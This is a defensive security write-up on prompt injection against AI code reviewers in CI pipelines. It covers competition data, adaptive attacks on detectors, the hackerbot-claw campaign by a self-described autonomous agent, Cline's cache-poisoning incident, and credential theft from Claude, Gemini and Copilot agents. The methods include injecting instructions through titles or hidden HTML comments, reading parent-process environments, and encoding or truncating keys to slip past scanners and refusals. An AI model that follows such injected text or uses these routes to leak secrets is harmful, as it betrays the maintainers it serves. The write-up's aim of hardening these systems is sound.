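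Much of this trial and error can happen out of the maintainers' sight. A public project's workflow file is visible to anyone and often contains the prompt. GitInject can rebuild the prompt from that file and send it straight to the model, which takes under five seconds per attempt, compared with one or two minutes for a live run. An attacker could do the same and open a merge request only once an attack works. Microsoft found someone trying attacks on a fork of a major documentation project whose AI workflow answered issues, apparently to rehearse in a similar way.

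### What happens when many people try

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models in about 272,000 attempts, far more than in GitInject, and 8,648 of them succeeded. The scenarios included code review, with attacks in merge-request descriptions, comments and configuration files. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it.

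Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate for coding tasks was 2.51%, lower than for other kinds of work. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found a successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. For each model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

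Unlike most attackers, participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to fool. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks.

Human results may understate what attackers with good software can do, though. OpenAI ran GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks, against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human participants.

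Changing models would not necessarily stop an attacker. When the organisers replayed attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with small changes. The organisers conclude that training alone is not enough and call for designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it.

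### Attacks built for a particular defence

A defence can do well against old attacks because its designers had those attacks in mind. An adaptive attacker targets the specific defence, trying an attack, seeing how the system responds, and using the response to improve the next attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way, covering both prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. For most of these defences, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

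The 12 include close relatives of each prompt-level measure in the first table:

- **Delimiters and repeated instructions.** Spotlighting marks text so that the model can tell what to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.
- **Training.** Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, went from 2% on fixed attacks to 96%.
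- **Classifiers.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor each let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks. PIGuard did best, at 71%.
- **A second run as a check.** MELON runs the model again with a harmless task in place of the user's request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

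Stacking several detectors didn't solve the problem. Many successful attacks read like ordinary office procedure, for instance by presenting the harmful action as a required step in the user's task. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of innocent text. That would be a nuisance in code review, where contributors routinely write legitimate instructions in build guides and comments to other developers.

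These attackers had plenty of computing power. When attacking the classifiers, they could also see the detector's confidence score, which a stranger on GitHub normally can't. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth running against unsophisticated attackers. However, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a separate study with a similar result, in which researchers bypassed all eight injection defences they examined.

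### Models from the second half of 2026

Two system cards from September 2026 show how much the models have improved since then. Both use a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks that Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, selected from its contests. OpenAI reports that an attacker had an 8.5% chance of success against GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1 overall and 0.3% in coding scenarios.

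Those attacks are a fixed set. Anthropic also reports results from a new version of Shade, an adaptive attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario. All the models below had step-by-step reasoning turned on, and "detectors" means the ones that inspect tool results.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, detectors on | Scenarios broken, detectors on |
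|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The detectors cut Fable 5.1's rate by more than three quarters, but the attacker still got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls these conditions highly permissive and notes that real attackers usually don't know their target's setup and risk detection if they keep trying. Both points matter less for a public project, because an attacker can read the workflow file and rehearse the attack elsewhere.

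The results for Fable 5.1 also depend on which model answered. When a safety classifier flags a request as related to cyberattacks, Anthropic's system passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test. All the successful attacks came from the older model's responses, and none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A maintainer who picks Fable 5.1 for its resistance may therefore get a weaker model for part of the work. Code review touches on security often enough to make this likely, and since the contributor writes the code, an attacker might be able to trigger the switch on purpose.

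Even after the 6,000 failed attempts, Willison still advised against deploying a system where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. In the example project, the maintainers can apply this advice by sorting the things the reviewer can still do by whether they could undo the damage. They can delete a misleading comment, so a resistant model and a warning in the prompt may be enough for that risk. But they can't undo a leak of the model key or recover money spent on the account, so the key needs a limit that holds even when the attacker fully controls the reviewer's output.

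## Choosing where the reviewer runs, so that project secrets are absent

A hijacked reviewer can't leak a credential that was never on its runner. On GitHub, the credentials a job can use depend largely on its trigger, the event that starts it. The example project's maintainers chose a trigger that makes the project's secrets available to the review job even when a stranger's merge request starts it. GitHub offers a safer trigger, but an AI reviewer can't work under it without further changes.

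### GitHub's triggers

The pull_request and pull_request_target triggers start a job when someone opens or updates a merge request. The workflow_run trigger starts a job when a run of another workflow is requested or finishes. The table shows what a job gets under each trigger when the merge request comes from a fork, according to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* and *Events that trigger workflows*. The default branch is the project's main line of code.

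| | pull_request | pull_request_target | workflow_run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | From the merge request, so the contributor can change it | From the default branch | From the default branch |
| Code that a normal checkout fetches | The project with the contributor's changes applied | The default branch | The default branch |
| Repository token | Read-only | Can write | Can write |
| Other secrets | None | Repository and organisation secrets | Repository and organisation secrets, even if the earlier run had none |

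Under pull_request, the contributor can rewrite the job, including deleting any tool allowlist the maintainers put in the workflow file. GitHub makes this safe by withholding secrets and write access from the job. Under pull_request_target, GitHub runs only the maintainers' workflow file and, by default, only their code, so it can supply secrets and a token with write access.

Projects break the second arrangement when a job checks out the fork's branch and then runs something from it, such as a build script or a test command. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". GitHub tells maintainers to ensure that the job only inspects the contributor's code as data. That rule is harder to keep with an AI reviewer because, even if the workflow runs nothing from the fork, a hijacked model with a shell can run commands that the contributor described in a title.

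### Why projects choose the riskier trigger

Under `pull_request`, a job triggered from a fork has no model key, so the reviewer can't call the model. The job's token is also read-only, so it couldn't post the review. The maintainers may not notice at first, because the workflow works when they test it on a branch inside the repository.

The quickest fix is to change the trigger to `pull_request_target`, as Isbarov and colleagues did with Google's reviewer. The rest of the workflow stays the same, including any step that checks out the contributor's code.

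*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of the monitoring company Datadog, includes a carefully written sample workflow that uses Claude to label merge requests. The model may read one file and edit one other, and ordinary code rejects any answer outside a list of three labels. But the sample uses the pull_request trigger, so on a fork's merge request it would have neither the model key nor permission to apply the label.

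### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In early 2026, an automated attacker scanned public repositories for exploitable workflows. It used a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw and described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, dates the campaign from February 21 to March 2 and names seven target repositories. Hamsen and colleagues used the account's activity log, which showed 16 merge requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories between February 27 and March 2.

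| Project | How the attacker's material reached the job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | The job ran a script from the fork | Attacker stole a repository token that could write |
| Akri | A comment started a job that ran a script from the fork | Attacker's commands ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | A shell treated a branch name as a command | Attacker's commands probably ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | A shell treated a filename as a command | Attacker pushed a harmless commit to a new branch |
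| ambient-code/platform | An AI reviewer loaded the fork's CLAUDE.md | Claude refused |
| Trivy | The job ran a setup step from the fork | Attacker stole a personal access token and took over the repository |
| RustPython | A shell treated a branch name as a command | Part of the command ran, then failed |

Sharma's totals vary between four, five and six successful attacks. The individual cases, together with Datadog's later confirmation, show that the attacker's commands ran in four projects and probably in a fifth. Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks, but the workflow logs and Datadog's account support his main findings.

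Most of these attacks would have worked without any AI on the victim's side, but they matter for an AI reviewer because they show how much the damage depends on the credentials in the job. At Datadog, the attacker's token could write to the repository, but organisation-wide rules blocked changes to the main branch and release tags, and the job held no critical secrets. At Trivy, a widely used security scanner, the job held a personal access token with far wider rights. The attacker used that token to push a commit nineteen minutes after the job ran. The attacker also made the repository private, deleted years of releases and uploaded a suspicious file to a marketplace for editor extensions.

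Hackerbot-claw's attack may have had further consequences. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) reports that attackers published malicious versions of the Python packages LiteLLM and Telnyx in March, after a compromised Trivy dependency exposed a token. StepSecurity traced the Trivy compromise to a pull_request_target workflow that someone had exploited three weeks earlier, which fits the timing of hackerbot-claw's attack.

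The ambient-code project had the kind of reviewer the example project wants. Its job used pull_request_target, checked out the fork, and gave Claude a token that could change code. The attacker replaced CLAUDE.md with instructions to edit the project's front page, push the edit and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack in both merge requests and warned the maintainers. Sharma calls the model's detection the only defence that held, though the harness also limited the model to commands for reading issues and merge requests and posting comments. Those limits would have stopped the edit and the push, but not the false approval, because the model could still post comments.

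### GitHub's changes to pull_request_target

GitHub had begun to restrict the trigger before the campaign. Until December 8, 2025, the trigger used the workflow file from the merge request's target branch. An attacker could target an old branch that still contained a vulnerable workflow, even after the maintainers had fixed the file on the default branch. Since that date, GitHub has always used the workflow file from the default branch (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025).

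In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard checkout step that refuses to fetch a fork's code in a pull_request_target job, or in a workflow_run job that follows a merge request. It planned to add the same check to older supported versions in July. For an AI reviewer, this also keeps the fork's CLAUDE.md out of the working folder. But the check doesn't apply to jobs that start from a comment, and it covers only the checkout step, so a job can still fetch the code with an ordinary Git command. Projects that pin the step to an exact version, as security advisers often recommend, have to upgrade it themselves. Projects can also turn the check off with the allow-unsafe-pr-checkout setting.

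The same month, GitHub (2026) introduced policies that let an organisation control which events and people can start workflows. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that GitHub would block the trigger in all public repositories from that date, unless one of these policies explicitly allows it. GitHub had first planned to begin on November 2. It then scheduled two two-hour trial blocks so that maintainers could see which workflows would fail. A project that needs the trigger can allow it for a single workflow file and keep it blocked for everything else.

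Fiedler and Larson have removed the dangerous triggers from the organisations that the Python Software Foundation looks after. That is a good solution for projects that don't need secrets in jobs that strangers start. An automatic AI reviewer needs a model key in those jobs, so its maintainers have to find a safe place for the key before they can remove the triggers too.

### GitLab's fork pipelines

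Under its 2025 rules, GitLab ran the pipeline (its name for a set of jobs) for a fork's merge request inside the fork, with the fork's configuration, runners and variables. GitLab stores secrets as variables, so the original project's secrets, including its model key, were absent from the pipeline.

A member of the original project could instead run the fork's pipeline in that project, after a warning. The configuration still came from the fork's branch, but the jobs could use the original project's variables and runners. In one respect this is riskier than GitHub's pull_request_target, because the contributor writes the jobs that receive the secrets. Marking a variable as protected reduces the risk, because GitLab gives protected variables only to pipelines on protected branches and tags, and to those for some merge requests within the project, but not from forks.

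Every GitLab job also receives a job token, which expires when the job ends and carries a limited set of the rights of whoever started the pipeline. That person is the contributor when the pipeline runs in the fork, but when a project member agrees to run it in the original project, the token carries that member's rights and can give the contributor's jobs some of a maintainer's access. An automatic reviewer on GitLab should therefore run outside the contributor's pipeline, in a job or service whose configuration the contributor can't edit.

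### Splitting the review into three jobs

On either platform, maintainers can divide the work so that the model never shares a machine with the token that posts its review. On GitHub, each job normally gets a new virtual machine and passes results to the next job as an artifact, a file that GitHub stores for the purpose. The three jobs are:

1. **Fetch.** Ordinary code collects the title, description, diff and any other files the reviewer needs, and saves them as data. It needs no secret beyond a token that can read the project.
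2. **Review.** The harness gives the data to the model and saves the model's answer. This job needs access to the model, though the key can stay outside the model's own process. It has no token that can write to the project.
3. **Publish.** Ordinary code checks the answer and posts it, using a token that the model never had.

The review job still has to start from a trigger that supplies secrets. Hamsen and colleagues tell maintainers to strictly avoid both pull_request_target and workflow_run. Taken literally, their advice rules out this design on GitHub. GitHub is more permissive and suggests restructuring complex workflows to separate the handling of outside code from access to secrets. GitHub's position seems reasonable for a reviewer that never runs the contributor's code, as long as someone checks every later change to the workflow file.

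One arrangement runs the fetch job under pull_request and the other two jobs under workflow_run. GitHub (2020) introduced workflow_run for much the same use, in which one workflow handles the merge request and a more privileged one analyses its artifacts and posts comments. The arrangement suits a project that also wants to build or test the contributor's code. However, the contributor can rewrite the fetch job, so they control everything in the artifact, including the merge request's number. GitHub's example code checks that this number is an integer, which stops a contributor from putting a command there but not from entering the number of someone else's merge request. The publish job therefore has to confirm that the number matches the commit that started the run.

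The maintainers also can't rely on the event itself for the number. Isbarov and colleagues found that GitHub leaves the event's list of merge requests empty when the merge request comes from a fork. In their test, a workflow that depended on this list never ran for outsiders.

The other arrangement puts all three jobs in one pull_request_target workflow and never checks out the fork. The contributor can't change any of the jobs, and GitHub supplies the correct merge request number. The project has to write a policy that allows this one file, and a later edit that runs code from the fork would expose the secrets. The example project doesn't need to run anything from the fork to review it, so this is the simpler choice.

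Splitting the work into steps gives much weaker protection than splitting it into jobs, because all the steps in a GitHub job share the same files and environment. Datadog's sample workflow passes the repository token only to its last step, after the model has finished. But the job begins with the standard checkout step, which saves a token on disk. A hijacked model that got past the restriction on its file tools might find that token. Separate jobs keep the token off the machine where the model runs, so the maintainers don't have to depend on that restriction.

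### How a shared cache connected Cline's jobs

Separate jobs can still leak credentials if an attacker can pass something from one to another. Cline kept its publishing credentials out of the job that ran its AI agent, but still lost control of one in February 2026. Cline's *Post-mortem* and Adnan Khan's original research, *Clinejection* (published under the name adnanthekhan), describe the attack path.

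On December 21, 2025, Cline added a job in which Claude answered new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the workflow pasted the issue's title into the prompt. The model could run shell commands. The job had few other rights. Its token could read code and write to issues, and its only other direct secret was the Anthropic API key.

However, the job ran on the default branch and shared a cache with the nightly release jobs. Jobs use a cache to avoid downloading the same files again. At the time, any job on that branch could write to it, even if its workflow never mentioned caching. An attacker could use this as follows:

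1. The attacker puts instructions in an issue title, and the model runs a command that brings the attacker's code onto the runner.
2. The code can't overwrite existing cache entries, so it fills the cache past its 10-gigabyte limit, and GitHub deletes older entries.
3. The code saves altered files under the names that the nightly release jobs will look for.
4. The release jobs load those files overnight. The attacker's code now runs beside the publishing credentials and can send them out.

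Until November 2025, GitHub removed excess entries only once a day. It then began removing them immediately, which let an attacker complete the first three steps in a single run.

The credentials were also less separate than their names implied. The marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tied each token to a publisher, and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, tied its token to a package. Cline used the same publisher and package for nightly and production releases, so a token stolen from a nightly job could publish to ordinary users.

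Khan tested the prompt injection in a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed the injected instructions every time. Khan reported the flaw on January 1, tried to reach Cline three more times, and published the research on February 9 after getting no useful reply. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token still worked, although the management page Cline checked showed no active tokens. The next day Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have valid credentials, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

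On February 17, somebody used the still-valid token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was that the package also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' computers. The release was available for about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code and no unauthorised releases through its other channels, but whoever held the token could have published something much more harmful.

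How the attacker got in is not entirely clear. Cline's post-mortem presents the issue job as the cause. Khan found failed nightly runs from January 31 to February 3 that showed signs of Khan's own public tool for cache attacks, but could not confirm that the attacker had started with an issue. Neither account identifies the issue that carried the attack.

Cache attacks predate AI agents. Fiedler and Larson describe one in December 2024 that put malicious versions of the Ultralytics package on PyPI, Python's package registry, after an attacker got in through a pull_request_target workflow. In the Cline attack, the attacker needed only an issue title to get in. Since June 2026, GitHub has blocked this route by default (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Jobs that outsiders can start may read the default branch's cache but can't write to it. A workflow can opt out, so it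 is still worth copying Cline's fix, which was to stop using caches in every workflow that handles publishing credentials.

### Other things that jobs share

The example project's maintainers should look for anything else that the review job can write and a more privileged job will later read. This includes artifacts, which the split depends on. A publish job should unpack an artifact into a temporary folder, as GitHub's example does, because a file unpacked into the working folder might replace a script that the job is about to run. The job must also treat the contents as text and never paste them into a shell command. Otherwise a hijacked reviewer could take over the publish job and use its token.

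Self-hosted runners are another risk because, unlike GitHub's runners, they may keep files and running programs from one job to the next. A hijacked reviewer could leave behind a program that waits for a release job. GitHub tells maintainers who use their own runners for pull_request_target to isolate those runners from internal systems and never reuse them between runs.

Branches can also connect jobs, because GitHub runs workflow files from unmerged branches when someone pushes to them. An attacker who can create a branch in the project may therefore be able to add a job that reads the project's secrets. GitHub doesn't start new runs for pushes made with the automatic token, but it does for pushes made with a personal access token like the one stolen from Trivy. Hamsen and colleagues recommend keeping important secrets in an environment, a named group of secrets that GitHub releases only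 to jobs on approved branches.

That rule doesn't exclude every review job. Since December 2025, GitHub has treated a pull_request_target job as running on the default branch, so a review job of that type would meet the condition if the maintainers reserve the release secrets for the default branch. The contributor can't edit the workflow file to request those secrets, but a maintainer could request them by mistake.

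### Hosted reviewers, approval and refusing forks

A project can also run the reviewer outside GitHub Actions. Datadog runs BewAIre on its own infrastructure, where it receives events from GitHub, extracts the diff, and uses a two-stage model pipeline to classify each change as benign or malicious. BewAIre raised an alert 33 seconds after hackerbot-claw opened its first merge request against Datadog. Because a hosted reviewer isn't a job in the repository, it doesn't receive the project's workflow secrets, and the contributor can't change its configuration.

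Somebody has to run and pay for that server, or the project has to trust a vendor to run it. The server also needs its own credentials to use the model and post comments. If one service reviews many projects with the same credentials, a hijacked review in one project could affect the others. The maintainers would need to work out again what a hijacked reviewer could reach from the new machine, and a vendor may not give them enough detail to do it.

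Human approval is easier to set up but takes more work to operate. When a first-time contributor opens a merge request, GitHub may require a maintainer to approve the pull_request run. The approved run still has no secrets, so approval alone doesn't give the reviewer its model key. The other trigger, pull_request_target, starts without manual approval (The Hacker News, 2026), and Cloud Posse's *Security Update* warns that its security boundary differs from that of pull_request.

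Maintainers can make the privileged job wait for a label that only they can apply. Datadog Security Labs recommends this for workflows that need the trigger, but says it isn't foolproof. The contributor might change the text between approval and review. The Hacker News describes a version of this attack on Claude Code's GitHub action, in which someone edits a trusted user's issue after it has started the workflow but before Claude reads it. The job should therefore read a saved copy of exactly what the maintainer approved. Even then, the maintainer has to spot any injection before applying the label, which takes much of the time the reviewer was supposed to save.

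An automatic check on the contributor's identity is quicker. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory about hackerbot-claw, recommends running workflows only for trusted collaborators. Such checks can have mistakes. The write-access check in Claude Code's action, for example, also let in any account that GitHub marked as a bot, and anyone can get such an account by registering a GitHub app. The researcher RyotaK reported the flaw in January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it within four days. GitHub now also holds suspicious runs until an owner approves them, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. This may catch some attacks, but a prompt injection written as a polite paragraph in a merge request's description might not look suspicious.

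GitHub Agentic Workflows, a GitHub product for running AI agents in Actions, does not process merge requests from forks by default, but a project can list particular forks to accept. The default is sensible for a general-purpose tool, since many projects want an agent only for their own team's work. The example project could list its regular contributors' forks, but newcomers would still get no review, and the maintainers most want help with newcomers' merge requests.

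The example project therefore chooses the three-job split. Its maintainers allow pull_request_target for one workflow file, never check out the fork, turn off caching in the release job, and give only the publish job a token that can comment. GitHub still creates a token for the review job, but the maintainers remove its permissions. The reviewer's reach falls from eight entries to six, because the hijacked model no longer has a useful repository token and can't change other comments. It can still read the merge request and public files, read the model key, change the runner's disk, choose the text of one comment, send data to any server, and spend the model account's balance.

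## Removing the credentials that remain: access tokens, identity tokens and the model key

After the split into three jobs, the example project's review job has no release secrets and no token that can post, but it still needs the model key. The runner may also hold credentials that nobody put there on purpose, because GitHub's standard steps save some by default and vendors' ready-made actions request others. The table lists the places to check.

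| Credential | Where a hijacked reviewer could find it | How to remove it | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token saved by the checkout step | Git's settings, or a file in the runner's temporary folder | Set `persist-credentials` to `false`, or skip the checkout | Reading the files, but later Git commands can't log in |
| Tokens and keys passed to the agent's step | The agent's own environment variables | Pass them only to the job that uses them | The review, but command-line tools in that step lose their GitHub login |
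| The same strings in neighbouring processes | Environment variables of the program that started the agent, and of its tool servers | Run those programs outside the agent's container | The review, and any tools the agent reaches through a gateway |
| Variables for requesting an identity token | The job's environment variables | Remove the `id-token: write` permission | Everything except logging in to outside services |
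| Model API key | The harness's environment variables | Keep it in a proxy outside the agent's container | The review, if the harness can send its model requests to a different address |

Vendors have often tried to hide the credential from the model instead of removing it. Between April and June 2026, three groups of researchers published ways around these measures.

### The token that the checkout step saves

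The checkout step saves its token so that later Git commands can log in, and deletes the saved copy only during job cleanup, after the agent has finished. Up to version 5, the step wrote the token into the repository's Git settings. Version 6 moved it to a separate file in the runner's temporary folder, and GitHub's *Checkout v7* still lists saving the token as the default.

The move helps prevent accidental leaks. Schindelin (2026), in *ci*, a patch to the Git project's own workflows, calls it an improvement because people sometimes upload or cache a whole working folder, which used to include the token. The move does much less against a hijacked reviewer, because Git has to be able to find the token, and a program running beside Git can usually find it too. The Claude reviewer that Isbarov and colleagues attacked used version 6, and their instruction-file attacks could still steal its token.

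The copy of the repository token on disk mattered in those experiments because other protections worked. The sandbox removed the token from the environment of shell commands and blocked connections to outside servers, so the simplest attacks failed. The attack that succeeded read the token from disk and posted it in a comment.

Isbarov and colleagues then turned off `persist-credentials` and repeated nine attacks that had worked before. The three that tried to steal the repository token failed. The other six still stole the Gemini key, ran up the model bill or made the reviewer miss a flaw. This was the only defence they measured that didn't disrupt any of the five ordinary review tasks.

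However, turning the setting off removes only one copy of the token. Google's reviewer already had it off, and the researchers still recovered a GitHub token from the runner's temporary folder, so something other than the checkout step had probably left it there. Maintainers should inspect a real runner again after changing the setting.

In the example project, only the fetch job might need a checkout, and only of the default branch. The maintainers turn the setting off there because the fetch job passes files to the review job. If the fetch job used an older version of the checkout step and packed up the whole folder, the review job would receive the saved token along with the files. An automatic token would no longer work, since it expires when the fetch job ends. But the step saves whatever token the maintainers give it, and a personal access token would still work.

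### Comment and Control

A harness that removes secrets from the shell commands it starts still holds its own copy. A shell command may be able to read that copy, as in the attack that took Gemini CLI's key from its parent process.

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks that used this weakness against agents from three vendors. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found the first case and worked on the others with researchers including Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The name plays on "command and control", the channel attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. These attacks used GitHub as that channel, sending instructions to the agents through titles, issues and comments and retrieving credentials through comments and commits.

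The first target, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, checks merge requests for vulnerabilities and is the closest to the example project's reviewer. It put the merge request's title straight into the prompt, set no limits on Claude's tools, and let Claude's process inherit every environment variable. Guan opened a merge request with instructions in the title. Claude ran a command that lists running programs and their environment variables, then reported the Anthropic key and the repository token as a security finding. The action posted that finding as a comment. The same text went into the job's log, where an attacker could collect it with less risk of a maintainer noticing.

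Anthropic rated this flaw 9.4 out of 10 (critical) on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities. It blocked the command Guan used, added security advice to the documentation, and said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that the system's process files contain the same information as the blocked command's output. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, though, Guan did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

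The second target was Google's Gemini CLI Action. Instructions in an issue's title and comments led Gemini to post its own API key as a public comment. SecurityWeek reports that Google responded by adding warnings to the system prompt. This change left the agent with the same tools and key.

GitHub had done more to protect the third target, its Copilot agent, which writes code for issues that people assign to it. Besides training and prompts, Copilot had three protections outside the model:

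- **An environment filter** removed secrets from the variables that shell commands received. The program that started the shell still had them, and so did a tool server running beside it. A shell command could read both.
- **A secret scanner** checked each change for text in the format of known tokens before Copilot pushed it. Copilot had encoded the stolen text, so nothing matched.
- **A firewall** blocked servers that were not on a list. GitHub was on the list, because the agent has to push its work there.

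Guan put the instructions in an HTML comment inside an issue. GitHub doesn't display such comments, but the model reads them. Someone in the project then had to assign the harmless-looking issue to Copilot, so this attack was less automatic than the other two. Copilot committed a 158-kilobyte file to a merge request, and the file contained four credentials.

GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan supplied the filter's code, which showed that GitHub had meant to keep these credentials from the agent. It then described the exposure as an architectural limitation. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* notes that GitHub's security roadmap, published in March, already included more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic in Actions.

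A stranger can attack the merge-request reviewer this way only if jobs from forks receive secrets, as the example project's review job does. The vendors paid Guan's team bounties of $100, $1,337 and $500. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none issued a public advisory or a CVE number, so a project that had pinned its action to an older version might never have learned that it needed to upgrade.

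Researchers described the same kind of theft at the Black Hat security conference in August. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that they took API keys and GitHub tokens from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex workflows in the vendors' own repositories. The vendors shipped similar default configurations to their users.

### From an issue to an identity token to write access

Some credentials grant no access by themselves but can be used to obtain it. GitHub can confirm a job's identity to outside services through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for this purpose. If a job has the `id-token: write` permission, GitHub gives it two environment variables, which hold an address and a token for calling it. The job can use them to request an identity token, a signed statement of which workflow is running in which repository. An outside service can check the signature and grant access, so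 the project doesn't have to store a password for that service.

Claude Code's GitHub action uses this to get a more powerful token. It requests an identity token from GitHub and sends it to Anthropic's server, which returns a token for the Claude GitHub App. That token can write to the repository's code, issues, merge requests and workflow files. Any program that obtains the two variables can make the same exchange.

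A job's list of permissions can therefore understate what the job can change. Anthropic's default workflow had read-only permission for code, issues and merge requests, plus permission to request an identity token. Under the procedure for working out reach, the two variables go on the list of what the reviewer can read, and following them adds the project's code to the list of what it can change.

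In *Poisoning Claude Code* (GMO Flatt Security, June 1, 2026), RyotaK followed this path from a public issue to a test commit. The attack began with the faulty check that trusted any bot account. The action has a "tag mode", which responds when someone mentions Claude, and an "agent mode", which runs a prompt from the workflow file. Only tag mode also checked that a human had started it.

1. The attacker registers a GitHub App, installs it on their own repository, and uses it to open an issue in the target project. GitHub allows this on any public repository, even if its owners never installed the app.
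2. The action sees a bot account and lets the job run. Claude fetches the issue, and text in it leads Claude to read its own environment variables. It can do this with simple file-reading commands that Claude Code runs without asking for approval.
3. Claude writes the variables into the issue with a tool that the workflow provides for updating issues.
4. The attacker copies them, makes the exchange with Anthropic's server, and uses the resulting token to change the project's code.

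Anthropic's repository for the action had a similar workflow. An attacker could have changed the action's code there, and the change would have spread to the projects that use the action. Anthropic fixed this on January 16 by making agent mode check for a human too.

#### Chaining two workflows

RyotaK also found an attack that did not need a bot account. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start it and gave the job a token that could edit issues. By default, Claude's summary of its work appeared on a public page. A stranger could open an issue that made Claude include the token in that summary.

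The token could not change code, but it could edit other people's issues. The attacker would wait for a trusted user to open an issue that mentioned Claude, then edit it after the second workflow had started but before Claude read the text. That workflow had permission to request an identity token, so the attacker could steal the two variables and get write access as before.

The timing would be difficult, because the attacker would need a token whose job was still running when a trusted user happened to call Claude. The attacker could keep opening issues to get new tokens, or try to make the first job run longer. A time limit would make both harder. In one of Anthropic's sorting workflows, the step that ran Claude had a limit of five minutes.

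Anthropic turned off the public summary by default and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. It also restricted some command arguments and removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude Code launches. This took several rounds between February and April because RyotaK kept finding ways around the fixes. RyotaK lists the flaws as fixed from version 1.0.94 of the action.

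Anthropic scored these flaws 7.8 under CVSS version 4.0, below the 9.4 it gave Guan's. The scores are a poor guide to what a maintainer could lose. Guan's attack on Claude exposed a model key and a token that expires with the job, while RyotaK's could have altered software that thousands of projects run.

RyotaK advises against the setting that lets people without write access start the action, even in a job with few permissions, because the Anthropic key alone is worth stealing. By June, RyotaK had reported about 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. The example project has to accept merge requests from strangers, so it can't follow RyotaK's advice if it uses that action, but it can make sure that a hijacked Claude finds nothing of value.

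The maintainers start by removing `id-token: write` from the review job, which doesn't need it because the publish job posts the review with its own token. If they use Anthropic's action, they also have to pass it the review job's own token, because by default it looks for the app's more powerful one. Projects that use identity tokens to log in to a cloud service should do so in a different job, because GitHub grants the permission to the whole job and the agent's step would also have the variables used to request a token.

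### A clean shell and a file reader that still had the key

Microsoft found that Claude Code's file-reading tool could reach the model key even though Anthropic's protection for shell commands was on. That protection ran shell commands without the secrets inside Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox, and the action turned it on automatically whenever people without write access could start a job. The file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox.

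Two further defences, Claude's own refusals and GitHub's scanner, then failed. Claude would probably have refused a direct request to print an API key, so the researchers presented the task as a compliance review and had Claude leave out the part that identifies the string as a key. Claude complied, and without that part the key also got past the scanner. The attacker could restore the missing part because it is the same for every Anthropic key. Depending on the workflow, the shortened key could leave through a web request, an issue comment or the job's log.

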